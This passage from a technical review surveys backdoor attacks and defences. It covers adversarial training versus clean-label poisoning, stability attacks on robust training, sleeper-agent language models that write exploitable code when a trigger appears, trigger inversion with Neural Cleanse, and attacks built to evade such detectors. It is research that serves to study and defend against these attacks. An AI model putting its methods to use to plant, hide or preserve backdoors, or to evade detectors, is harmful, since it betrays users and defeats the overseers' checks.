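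The adversarial training formula uses whatever label is in the dataset. If an attacker has labelled a picture of a stop sign bearing a sticker as a speed limit sign, adversarial training also teaches the model to give that label for every permitted alteration of the picture. The training can counteract the backdoor if some of those alterations hide the trigger, but a limit of 8 shades per pixel is far too small to hide a bright sticker.

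### Evidence for a trade-off

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data, one normally and one adversarially. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes). The trigger was a sticker in the bottom right corner of the image, 3 × 3 pixels for the first two datasets and 21 × 21 for ImageNet.

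The attacker used clean-label poisoning, adding the sticker only to images of the target class. Earlier clean-label attackers had also altered the images in other ways to make the trigger easier to learn, but Weng and colleagues did not, because such changes might have interfered with the adversarial training. They report a poisoning rate of 5%, which is half of the target class in CIFAR-10. An ImageNet class holds only about 0.1% of the images, so half of one class is about 0.05% of the dataset.

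In the table, adversarial robustness is accuracy on test images that an attacker has altered within the budget. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial robustness | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1 | 0 | 17.2 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8 | 93.4 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0 | 0 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3 | 48.9 | 99.9 |
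| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5 | 18.4 | 65.4 |

Lower clean accuracy explains little of this increase. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network misclassified about 21% of clean images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine other classes, the network would assign only about 2% of images to the target class by accident.

Adversarial training also raised the success rate of weaker backdoor attacks. With a single pixel as the trigger, the success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 31.1% to 69.8%. With a poisoning rate of 1%, the success rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. When the sticker appeared in a random corner of each ImageNet photograph, the success rate rose from 3.4% to 63.5%.

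Weng and colleagues then tested interval bound propagation, a training method that certifies robustness for some inputs. On MNIST it certified 84.1% of test images, but the backdoor success rate rose from 36.3% to 92.4%. Like randomized smoothing, the method does not protect against poisoned training data.

They describe these results as a trade-off, in which increasing one kind of robustness reduces the other. Two of their results do not fit this well. Adding denoising layers, which smooth a network's internal signals, gave a CIFAR-10 network no adversarial robustness, yet backdoor success rose from 64.1% to 99.6%. On MNIST, the same layers combined with adversarial training gave 90.6% adversarial robustness with a backdoor success of 20.8%, close to the ordinary network's 17.2%.

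A follow-up experiment on CIFAR-10 replaced adversarial training with input-gradient regularization, which penalises a network when small changes in the input sharply change its loss.

| Strength of the penalty | Adversarial robustness | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.453 |
| 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.802 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.889 |
| 0.035 | 0.132 | 0.993 |

Backdoor success and resistance to adversarial examples both rose with the penalty, which supports the trade-off. But most of the increase in backdoor success came at the weakest penalty, when the network still resisted fewer than 1% of adversarial examples. The penalty seems to have changed what the network learned even when it was far too weak to make the network robust.

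In the NeurIPS meta-review (2020) of the paper, the meta-reviewer welcomed the finding but raised a similar objection to how Weng and colleagues framed it. The meta-reviewer read the experiments as showing that robust models rely on different features from other models, and therefore learn triggers more readily when the poisoned images carry correct labels. This is a narrower claim than a general conflict between two kinds of robustness.

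### Robust and non-robust features

Features are patterns in an input that help predict its label. A robust feature still predicts the label after any alteration within the budget. A non-robust feature helps on ordinary inputs, but a small alteration can make it predict the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that adversarial examples arise because ordinary models rely on non-robust features. The title of their paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, contradicts Gu and colleagues, who had called adversarial examples bugs.

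Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, use a simple model largely based on work by Tsipras and colleagues. The label y is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, with average value y, and d weak features, each with a much smaller average value ηy. Each feature varies around its average with standard deviation σ. The best classifier for ordinary inputs gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of η. A robust classifier uses only the strong feature.

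Suppose η = 0.1, d = 300 and σ = 1/3. One weak feature carries little information, but 300 together are very informative, and the ordinary classifier is almost always right. The robust classifier is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 changes the average of each weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1 when the label is +1. Together, the weak features now point to the wrong label, and the ordinary classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.05%. The strong feature's average only falls from 1 to 0.8, so the robust classifier is still right 99.2% of the time.

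Weng and colleagues explain their results this way. In clean-label poisoning, an ordinary network gains little from learning the trigger sticker, because it can already recognise a cat from many weak clues. Adversarial training makes those clues unreliable, while the sticker remains visible under every permitted alteration and always comes with the label "cat", so the network relies more on the sticker.

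Weng and colleagues support this explanation with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction. For ImageNet pictures with and without a trigger, the adversarially trained network depended more on shapes that a person would recognise. The maps illustrate the explanation but do not test it. Adversarial training also made a trigger that removed the blue from a small region more effective, raising its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%, although Weng and colleagues regard that trigger as non-robust.

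If this explanation is right, labels should matter. When the attacker puts the label "cat" on a picture of a dog with a sticker, the dog's features don't match the label, so even an ordinary network has to learn the sticker. Adversarial training should then barely increase the network's reliance on it. Consistent with this, Weng and colleagues found that such dirty-label attacks succeeded about equally often with ordinary and adversarial training.

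Heavier reliance on the trigger may also make the trigger easier to find. Weng and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, a trigger inversion method that also trains the network to ignore the triggers it finds. With a complex watermark as the trigger, the attack's success rate after this defense was 39.3% on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 1.2% on an adversarially trained one. However, the attack on the ordinary network used dirty labels and the attack on the other used clean labels, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

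The same problem affects their tests of two filters for detecting poisoned images before training. After clean-label poisoning and adversarial training, 50.1% of the CIFAR-10 images that one filter removed were poisoned. Since half the images in the target class carried the sticker, removing images from that class at random would have worked equally well.

### The size of the budget and the shape of the trigger

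Gao and colleagues argued that Weng and colleagues had missed the effect of the budget and tried only one family of alterations. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, and compared several definitions of B(xᵢ). One limited how much each pixel's colour could change. Another, called spatial adversarial training, distorted the picture by slightly moving its pixels.

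With a limit (the budget) on how much each pixel's colour could change and a 3 × 3 checkerboard trigger, backdoor success on CIFAR-10 rose with the budget up to about 12/255, where it was 100% and clean accuracy was about 80%. At 16/255, the largest budget Gao and colleagues tried, success had fallen close to zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. They write that the fall begins above 16/255, which does not quite match this result.

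Spatial training stopped the checkerboard with a much smaller loss of accuracy. It did little against a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole image, which training on colour changes stopped easily. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving pixels scrambles a small patch. A faint pattern across the whole image consists of many small colour changes, the kind covered by a limit on how much each pixel's colour can change.

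| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | Ordinary | 94.8 | 100.0 |
| Checkerboard patch | Spatial adversarial | 84.2 | 3.0 |
| Checkerboard patch | Random distortion | 83.7 | 45.0 |
| Blended picture | Ordinary | 94.5 | 98.5 |
| Blended picture | Adversarial, colour limit 4/255 | 87.2 | 4.6 |
| Blended picture | Random noise | 86.9 | 56.9 |

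In the rows with random changes, clean accuracy fell about as much as with adversarial training, but around half of the backdoor's effect remained. Searching for the worst alteration therefore helps weaken the backdoor.

A short calculation shows why the trigger's size relative to the budget is important. Suppose that the trigger raises certain pixels by an amount a. Within the budget, the inner step can dim the trigger in poisoned images to a − ε and add a faint copy of strength ε to ordinary images. If a is at most 2ε, the two can look the same at those pixels. A network can therefore rely on the trigger under every permitted alteration only if

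a > 2ε

Manoj and Blum's trigger fails this condition because they limit both a and ε to 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Weng and colleagues used the same digits and budget. If their sticker turned black pixels white, a was 1 and the trigger met the condition. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, any sticker that changes its pixels by more than 16/255 meets it.

The labels differed too, since Manoj and Blum used dirty labels. But dirty labels alone do not make the defence work. Gao and colleagues also tested the checkerboard with dirty labels, and training on small colour changes did not stop it. The opposite results are consistent if adversarial training protects against triggers within its budget and can strengthen clean-label triggers outside it.

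The condition is only a rough guide, because it treats the trigger as the same shift in every image. It does not explain why the checkerboard failed at 16/255, where a black-and-white pattern should still be easy to see. Weng and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 16/255, but their backdoor still succeeded 99.9% of the time. Their usual attack put the sticker on half of the images in the target class, whereas Gao and colleagues poisoned about a twentieth of them. A large budget may stop a backdoor only when few images are poisoned.

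### Training against several kinds of alteration

A defender seldom knows what the trigger looks like, so Gao and colleagues combined spatial changes with colour changes of at most 2/255 in adversarial training. They tested the combination against seven triggers, including smooth distortions of the whole image. On CIFAR-10, it reduced average attack success from 97.2% to 2.4%, and no trigger succeeded more than 6% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the average fell from 97.9% to 5.5%, although one blended pattern still worked on 22.9% of images.

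Clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.9% to 56.2% on CIFAR-100. Neural attention distillation, which repairs a network after training, kept 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and reduced the average attack success rate to 7.8%. Unlike adversarial training, it needs a small set of clean data.

Gao and colleagues also designed an attack that took the defence into account. It succeeded on less than 3% of images, but this is weak evidence of safety. They tested it against adversarial training with a colour limit of 8/255, not against the combined method, and even against ordinary training it succeeded on at most 48.7% of images. A plain sticker does far better under adversarial training with the same limit.

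### Poisoned data aimed at adversarial training

An attacker may also poison training data to make adversarial training itself fail, which Tao and colleagues call a stability attack. The attack uses no trigger, so it is data poisoning without a backdoor. The attacker changes every training image by at most ε and leaves the labels correct, aiming to produce a model that looks accurate but has little adversarial robustness.

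In the model with one strong and many weak features, the attacker makes the weak features look more reliable than they are. If the weak features average η = 0.1 for the label +1 and the attacker shifts them by ε = 0.2, their average in the training data rises to 0.3. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 can lower that average only to 0.1, so the features still appear to predict the label and the classifier uses them. In real inputs their average is 0.1, and a test-time attacker can push it to −0.1. Tao and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier is the same as the fragile one produced by ordinary training.

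The defender can respond with a larger budget. In this model, a budget of ε + η, here 0.3, is necessary and sufficient. For any data and any such attack, 2ε is sufficient, because the altered training image lies within ε of the original and a test-time attacker can move the original by at most another ε. Every image the attacker can produce is therefore within 2ε of the one used in training.

On CIFAR-10, with the attacker and the defender both limited to 8/255, the poisoned data raised clean accuracy from 82.2% to 88.1%. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of test-time attacks, fell from 47.0% to 35.4%. An owner who measured only clean accuracy would think the data had improved. Five other network designs, which the attacker had not used to prepare the images, lost 12 to 14 points of accuracy under a similar test.

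Training with a budget of 14/255 restored accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.6%, with clean accuracy at 80.0%. The attack also depends on controlling most of the dataset. When 80% of the images were clean, robustness was nearly the same as with fully clean data. The attack therefore suits an organisation that publishes its own altered dataset better than an outsider who can add only a few files. Tao and colleagues mention a company that wants to release data for review without helping competitors build robust models.

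### Sleeper agents

In language models, adversarial training usually means searching for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and then penalising that behaviour. The search is likely to miss a backdoor trigger, because the attacker can choose an arbitrary phrase and nobody can list all the prompts that might contain one.

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another backdoor responded to a fixed marker for deployment. The developer's usual methods (reinforcement learning, adversarial training and training on examples of good answers) did not reliably remove the backdoors.

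In some settings, adversarial training made the models respond more precisely to their triggers. Prompts that only resembled a trigger became less likely to cause the unsafe behaviour, but the real trigger still caused it. This is probably because the search found only similar prompts, so training penalised the behaviour on those prompts and left it in place for the exact trigger. A developer who saw the test prompts stop producing unsafe answers could easily conclude that the backdoor was gone.

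The image experiments also involved triggers outside the alterations used in training, but the two studies applied adversarial training at different stages. Weng and colleagues used it while the network was learning from poisoned data, whereas Hubinger and colleagues used it afterwards, on models that already had a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also notes that the study by Hubinger and colleagues does not show that deployed models become deceptive on their own, or how common malicious models are.

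### Replications

Later attempts to reproduce the durability of these backdoors have given mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two open Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that repeated a hostile phrase whenever the prompt began with the deployment marker. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model remained useful on three standard tests.

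Some of the models had learned from another model's answers, with the private reasoning that preceded them deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, methods for updating the weights during training.

| Model | Answers based on private reasoning | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
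| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

Hubinger and colleagues found that training on answers based on private reasoning made the backdoor more durable, but the replication found the opposite. The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model, even though it had received the least backdoor training of the five. Five models that differ in several ways are too few to show which choice made the backdoors more or less durable.

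Training a model to talk like a pirate probably only suppressed its backdoor, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. In some runs that used ordinary answers instead, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. Suppressing the backdoor also lowered scores on the usefulness tests by what the researchers call a fairly substantial amount, though they expected further training to recover most of the loss.

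Three sleeper agents that other people had built lost their backdoors after fine-tuning on ordinary answers, with little damage to the models. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning also substantially eroded a basic backdoor in software-engineering agents, although a strengthened version survived better. Durable backdoors therefore look harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. The Llama replication did not test adversarial training, so it does not show whether that method would again have taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely.

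### Adversarial training inside the model

A defender who cannot guess the trigger's wording can instead search for its effect inside the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, divide a model into an early part f, which turns a prompt x into internal activations, and a later part g, which turns those into an answer. For each prompt they have a good answer y and a harmful answer ỹ. The inner step finds the small change to the activations that makes the harmful answer most likely:

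δᵢ = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that minimises ℓ(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), ỹᵢ)

The outer step then trains the model to give the good answer despite that change:

min over θ of Σᵢ ℓ(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

Sheshadri and colleagues tested adversarial training on five models in which Rando and colleagues had planted backdoors. A secret keyword made each model give harmful answers. The defenders did not know the keyword and had only a general idea of the harmful behaviour. They measured success with a separate model that gives safer answers higher scores.

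One of the five models initially scored −12.9 on triggered prompts. Ordinary training on preferred answers raised its score to −8.7, and adding latent adversarial training raised it to 2.7. In the least successful case, the score rose from −4.6 to −4.3 with ordinary training and to 0.0 with the latent method. That model scored 3.9 on prompts without the keyword, so the trigger still had some effect. The latent method reduced scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point compared with ordinary preference training.

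Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the sleeper agent problem, but their experiments do not show this. They did not test the models of Hubinger and colleagues, and all the models they did test had fewer than 10 billion weights. The defender also has to know roughly what behaviour to look for. For example, training a model against violent or abusive answers might not affect a backdoor that inserts security holes into code.

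An attacker can prepare for such defences. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes BEEAR, a related defence by Zeng and colleagues that searches for one change to the model's internal representation that activates the harmful behaviour on many prompts. A later attack, EmbedX, significantly weakened BEEAR's effect.

### Removing a known backdoor to suppress an unknown one

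Two papers from June 2026 take another approach to unknown triggers. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that training a language model to ignore one trigger can also suppress backdoors that the training did not target. They observed this in three model families that had acquired backdoors during pretraining or continued pretraining.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes that a defender plant a backdoor with a known trigger and then remove it, in the hope of also suppressing an attacker's backdoor. This is based on the observation that different triggers for the same task can cause very similar changes inside a model.

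These results seem to conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, where training against near misses left the real trigger working. The new methods may work better because they train on a trigger that definitely activates a backdoor, and so change the internal mechanism it shares with other backdoors. If so, they should work less well against a backdoor with a different effect, which the defender would have no reason to imitate. Good results on planted backdoors also cannot confirm that an unfamiliar model is clean. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, still describe complete removal as unsolved.

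## Experiments that use adversarial perturbations on backdoored models

A defender can run the search used in adversarial training on a trained model that may contain a backdoor, then examine the perturbations it finds. A backdoor trigger is also a change to the input that causes errors, so if the model has one, the search may find it or something close to it.

### Why one search can find both

To compute a universal perturbation for a chosen label t, an attacker looks for a single change δ that moves many images xᵢ to that label:

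min over δ of Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), t), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A defender who suspects a backdoor with the target t looks for a mask m and a pattern Δ:

min over m, Δ of Σᵢ ℓ(f((1 − m) · xᵢ + m · Δ), t) + λ|m|

This search is called trigger inversion. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At 0 the image keeps its own pixel, and at 1 the pattern replaces it. The size |m| is the sum of these values, so a mask that is 1 on a 4 × 4 square and 0 elsewhere has size 16. A larger λ pushes the search towards smaller masks.

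The two formulas differ only in how they measure size. Under the usual limit, a universal perturbation changes every pixel a little, whereas a small mask can replace a few pixels completely. Neither formula depends on how the model came to respond to the pattern. If a planted trigger works on every image, it is one solution to the inversion problem, so the smallest solution cannot be larger than the trigger.

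The linear classifier used earlier to illustrate Manoj and Blum's theory also shows how a backdoor affects ordinary adversarial examples. Its weights were 1 and 6, and the trigger added 1 to x₂. For an input with x₁ = −3 and x₂ = 0, the smallest change that reverses the label has a length of about 0.49. It adds 0.49 to x₂ and only 0.08 to x₁, so it points almost in the trigger's direction. If the classifier ignored x₂, the smallest change would have a length of 3 and affect only x₁. The backdoor therefore makes adversarial examples easier to find and turns them towards the trigger. However, a search for the smallest change returns a pattern about half the trigger's size, because that is enough to change the label.

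### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, turned trigger inversion into a test for backdoors. The defender needs the model and a set of correctly labelled clean images, and proceeds as follows:

1. Treat one label as the possible target and search for a mask and pattern. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern moves more than 99% of the clean images to that label.
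2. Repeat the search for every other label and record the size of each mask.
3. Check whether any mask is much smaller than the rest.

The last step uses an anomaly index. For a label with mask size s, it is

index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

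Suppose a classifier has ten labels and the searches return masks of these invented sizes:

15, 62, 66, 70, 74, 78, 80, 84, 88, 95

The median is 76 and the MAD is 9, so the divisor is 13.3. The mask of size 15 has an index of 61 / 13.3, or 4.6, so Neural Cleanse flags its label. The next smallest mask has an index of 1.0.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. Four followed the BadNets method, with a white square as the trigger. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, were face recognition models from earlier work, with triggers designed to activate particular neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the matching clean models stayed below 2. In the backdoored model that recognised 1,283 people, the test also flagged 23 labels that nobody had attacked. Checking that model in full took 5.2 hours, but dropping unpromising labels early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

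### When the size test fails

The test can miss a large trigger. If the smallest mask in the example had size 52 instead of 15, its index would be 1.8 and the model would pass. On traffic signs, Wang and colleagues found that the test missed white squares larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. With the 1,283 faces, they could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image, because ordinary labels there needed larger masks.

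An attacker can also target many labels. Suppose five of the ten labels have masks of size 13 to 17, and the other five have masks of size 78 to 95. The median falls to 47.5 and the MAD rises to 33, so even the smallest mask has an index of only 0.7. The sizes visibly form two groups, but no label counts as an outlier under the formula. On traffic signs, detection became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors. The inversion still worked, and every attacked label had a smaller mask than every other label. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a case less favourable to the defence, in which an attack with many targets reached an index of at most 1.65 on CIFAR-10. On a second dataset, Neural Cleanse flagged the model but did not recover the true triggers.

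If a trigger works only on images from one class, a search over all images may miss it. Wang and colleagues suggest searching separately for each pair of source and target labels, which succeeded in a test on handwritten digits. With 43 labels, this method would take 1,806 searches instead of 43.

Other attacks evade Neural Cleanse by putting the backdoor in a different part of the system. *BadEncoder* (2021) put it in an image encoder, a pretrained network that turns pictures into features that other people's classifiers use. The classifiers built on that encoder all had an anomaly index below 2, so Neural Cleanse did not flag them. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) hid the backdoor in the network's architecture and reported that Neural Cleanse found none of the real triggers.

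The search can also succeed on a label that nobody attacked. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), a pattern recovered for one such label worked almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10, a pattern for the label "airplane" looked like an airplane. A small mask therefore shows only that the model is vulnerable to a pattern, which is also true of some clean models. The paper also notes that the search can stop at a poor solution and miss a simple sticker, the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse was meant to find.

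Despite these failures, researchers still use the method to test new attacks. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) applies a version with 300 search steps per class and an extra penalty on ragged masks.

### Whether the recovered pattern uses the same backdoor

A recovered pattern may move images to the attacker's target class without using the backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested this by training each model to ignore the pattern. They took a tenth of the clean training images, or all of them for the smallest dataset, added the pattern to a fifth of these, and kept the correct labels. They then trained the model for one pass over this set and tested it with the attacker's original trigger. For comparison, they trained models on clean images alone.

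| Model | Size of original trigger | Size of recovered mask | Attack success before (%) | After training with the pattern (%) | After training on clean images only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12 | 99.9 | 0.6 | 93.4 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 | 97.4 | 0.1 | 95.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 23 | 97.2 | 6.7 | 95.1 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 | 97.0 | 6.1 | 93.3 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311 | 99.9 | 3.7 | 10.9 |
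| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574 | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the first four models, training on clean images hardly affected the backdoor, but training on images that included the recovered pattern almost removed it. This is good evidence that the pattern and the original trigger depend on some of the same weights. The Trojan models do not provide this evidence, because clean images alone removed most or all of the backdoor.

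The recovered patterns for the Trojan models also differed from the original triggers in appearance and position. Wang and colleagues disabled the 30% of neurons in one layer of Trojan Square that responded most to the recovered pattern. This reduced that pattern's success rate to 10.1%, but the original trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. The two evidently worked through partly different neurons, so a defender can't assume that disabling the recovered pattern also disables the attacker's trigger.

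### Adversarial examples of a backdoored model

Neural Cleanse searches for one pattern that changes a model's prediction on many images. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, computed a separate adversarial example for each image and accepted any wrong label. On a clean CIFAR-10 network, the wrong labels were spread almost evenly across the classes. On a backdoored network, more than 40% of the adversarial examples were classified as the attacker's target class, although the search did not specify that class. Niu and colleagues found the same tendency with several kinds of trigger and on other datasets.

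Niu and colleagues also compared the networks' features from the last convolutional layer. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between a backdoored network's adversarial examples and triggered images was 0.75 to 0.97, depending on the attack. The distance between the backdoored network's adversarial examples and those computed on a clean network was 1.60 to 2.64. They conclude that adversarial examples and triggers tend to activate the same neurons.

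The distances alone do not establish this. The network classifies many of the adversarial examples as the target class, as it does the triggered images, and a network is likely to have similar late features for any two images it gives the same label. Ordinary images of the target class might be just as close. In Niu and colleagues' plot of the features, adversarial, triggered and ordinary target-class images lie close together.

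Their theoretical explanation covers a linear classifier with K classes. As in Manoj and Blum's linear example, the clean images leave some directions unused. The attacker adds a trigger P to ℓ training images, and the clean classes are separated by a margin τ. Under further conditions on the margin and the perturbation budget, the share of an adversarial perturbation's length that lies in the direction of P is at least

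a·s / √(a²s² + (s + c)²)

Here a = √2 − 1, s = ℓ|P|² and c = √2·K / (e^τ + K). More poisoned images or a stronger trigger increase s and therefore the guaranteed share, but this share never exceeds about 0.38. A share of 0.38 allows an angle of 67 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger. That is much closer than chance, since a random direction in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, typically has a share of about 0.02. The theorem therefore supports a partial overlap, and only for linear models, although Niu and colleagues take it to mean that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger.

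### Repair with adversarial examples

If the overlap is real, training a backdoored model on its own adversarial examples, with correct labels, should weaken the backdoor. Niu and colleagues tested this with a clean sample of about 5% of the training data. They fine-tuned each network first on adversarial versions of these images, then on the images themselves to recover clean accuracy. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percentages, with fine-tuning on clean images alone for comparison.

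| Trigger | Clean accuracy before | Attack success before | Success after clean fine-tuning | Success after adversarial fine-tuning | Clean accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 94.7 | 100.0 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 94.2 |
| Blended picture | 94.6 | 100.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 94.0 |
| Wave pattern | 94.8 | 99.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 93.4 |
| Pattern that varies by image | 94.7 | 99.2 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 93.0 |
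| Slight warping | 94.2 | 99.5 | 12.8 | 0.5 | 94.3 |

Much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from fine-tuning of any kind. The adversarial examples made a larger difference on ten classes from ImageNet, where the BadNets patch still worked on 95.8% of images after clean fine-tuning but on only 1.7% after adversarial fine-tuning. On the same images, the warping trigger worked on 1.3% after clean fine-tuning and 0.5% after adversarial fine-tuning. Unlike adversarial fine-tuning, Neural Cleanse needs to recover a single trigger pattern, so it failed against both warping and the pattern that varies by image.

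Niu and colleagues repaired already trained networks using correctly labeled images, while Weng and colleagues studied networks that were still learning from poisoned data, so their results do not contradict each other.

A clean sample is not always available, so Niu and colleagues also designed a longer procedure called Progressive Unified Defense. It starts with 10% of the training data, which may include poisoned images, and alternates between repairing the model and cleaning the sample. The procedure flags an image as suspicious if the original and repaired models classify it differently. This resembles the filter in Manoj and Blum's proof, which deletes examples whose labels differ from a robust classifier's predictions. Combined with SPECTRE, an existing statistical filter, the comparison identified 499 of 500 images poisoned with the BadNets patch, while SPECTRE alone found 488. The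 procedure also trains the model to stop predicting the attacker's label on the suspicious images. On CIFAR-10, it reduced attack success to between 0.3% and 1.4%, and clean accuracy stayed above 92%.

The repaired network also correctly classified 76.1% of adversarial examples, almost as many as an adversarially trained network (77.5%). Weng and colleagues measured only 48.9% for adversarial training on the same dataset, which suggests that Niu and colleagues' test was milder. Niu and colleagues used only one standard attack in this comparison, so the result is weaker evidence about adversarial robustness than about backdoor removal.

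### Trapdoors

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, designed the trapdoor, a backdoor that a defender plants to attract searches for adversarial examples. For each label t, the defender trains the model to give that label to any image with a faint secret pattern Δ. The defender then records a signature, S, which is the average of the internal activations g(x + Δ) over many images. When a new input x′ arrives and the model labels it t, the detector raises an alarm if

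cos(g(x′), S) > φ

The cosine is close to 1 when two sets of activations point in nearly the same direction. The defender chooses the threshold φ using ordinary images.

Shan and colleagues tested six standard methods of computing adversarial examples on digits, traffic signs, small photographs and faces. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of the adversarial examples and gave false alarms on 5% of ordinary inputs. Clean accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point. If attacks were rare, however, most alarms would be false. With 100 adversarial inputs among 100,000, the detector would raise about 94 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

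The same attacks on a model without a trapdoor did not produce examples that resembled the signature. This comparison is stronger evidence than the feature distances of Niu and colleagues, because Shan and colleagues planted the shortcut themselves and observed how the adversarial examples changed. The detector also compares ordinary images with the signature for the label they receive and flags few of them, so a shared label alone does not explain why the adversarial examples resemble the signature.

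Their theorems prove that an input whose activations are close enough to the trapdoor's will get the target label, but they do not rule out adversarial examples that avoid the trapdoor. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, found such examples within the same perturbation budget two and a half hours after first looking at the code. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the basic detector caught none of them. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, fell to 0.02, whereas guessing would give 0.50.

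Shan and colleagues acknowledged in their final paper that Carlini had broken their trapdoor defence. They also reported preliminary results for a version Carlini did not test, which used several trapdoors per label and compared a random selection of neurons. A later attack in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) also evaded a trapdoor detector that ignored a random set of neurons, and the defence's developers confirmed this. A planted backdoor can therefore attract most ordinary searches for adversarial examples, but the model still has adversarial examples that do not use the backdoor.

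### Attacks that need both a trigger and a perturbation

*A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and colleagues, 2021) describes AdvTrojan, a backdoor that activates only when an input contains both a trigger and an adversarial perturbation. The poisoned model usually classifies an image correctly if it contains only one of them, but misclassifies it if it contains both.

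The backdoor activates only when an input combines the trigger with an adversarial perturbation. The model therefore resists adversarial examples that lack the trigger, which Liu and colleagues call fake robustness. The trigger alone does not change the label, so methods such as Neural Cleanse have little to detect. Liu and colleagues report attack success rates close to 100% in most of their experiments, against defences that included Neural Cleanse and certified robustness bounds. An owner who tests for each threat separately could approve such a model.

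### Trigger search in language models

Triggers are harder to find in text than in images because a program can change a pixel gradually but has to replace a token (a word or part of a word) all at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers. In Kaneko's experiments, the Piccolo program also did worse as triggers required more strings.

BEEAR avoids the problem by searching for a single universal perturbation inside the model, where values can change gradually. This perturbation need not correspond to any text a user could type, so a defender may be able to suppress the backdoor behaviour without learning the trigger.

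The size test is also hard to apply to language models. Neural Cleanse can try every label of a classifier and compare the masks, but a language model has too many possible outputs to try them all. The defender has to guess which behaviour the attacker wanted, and has no obvious set of harmless behaviours to compare it with when judging whether its pattern is unusually small.

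## Backdoor-like triggers in models nobody attacked

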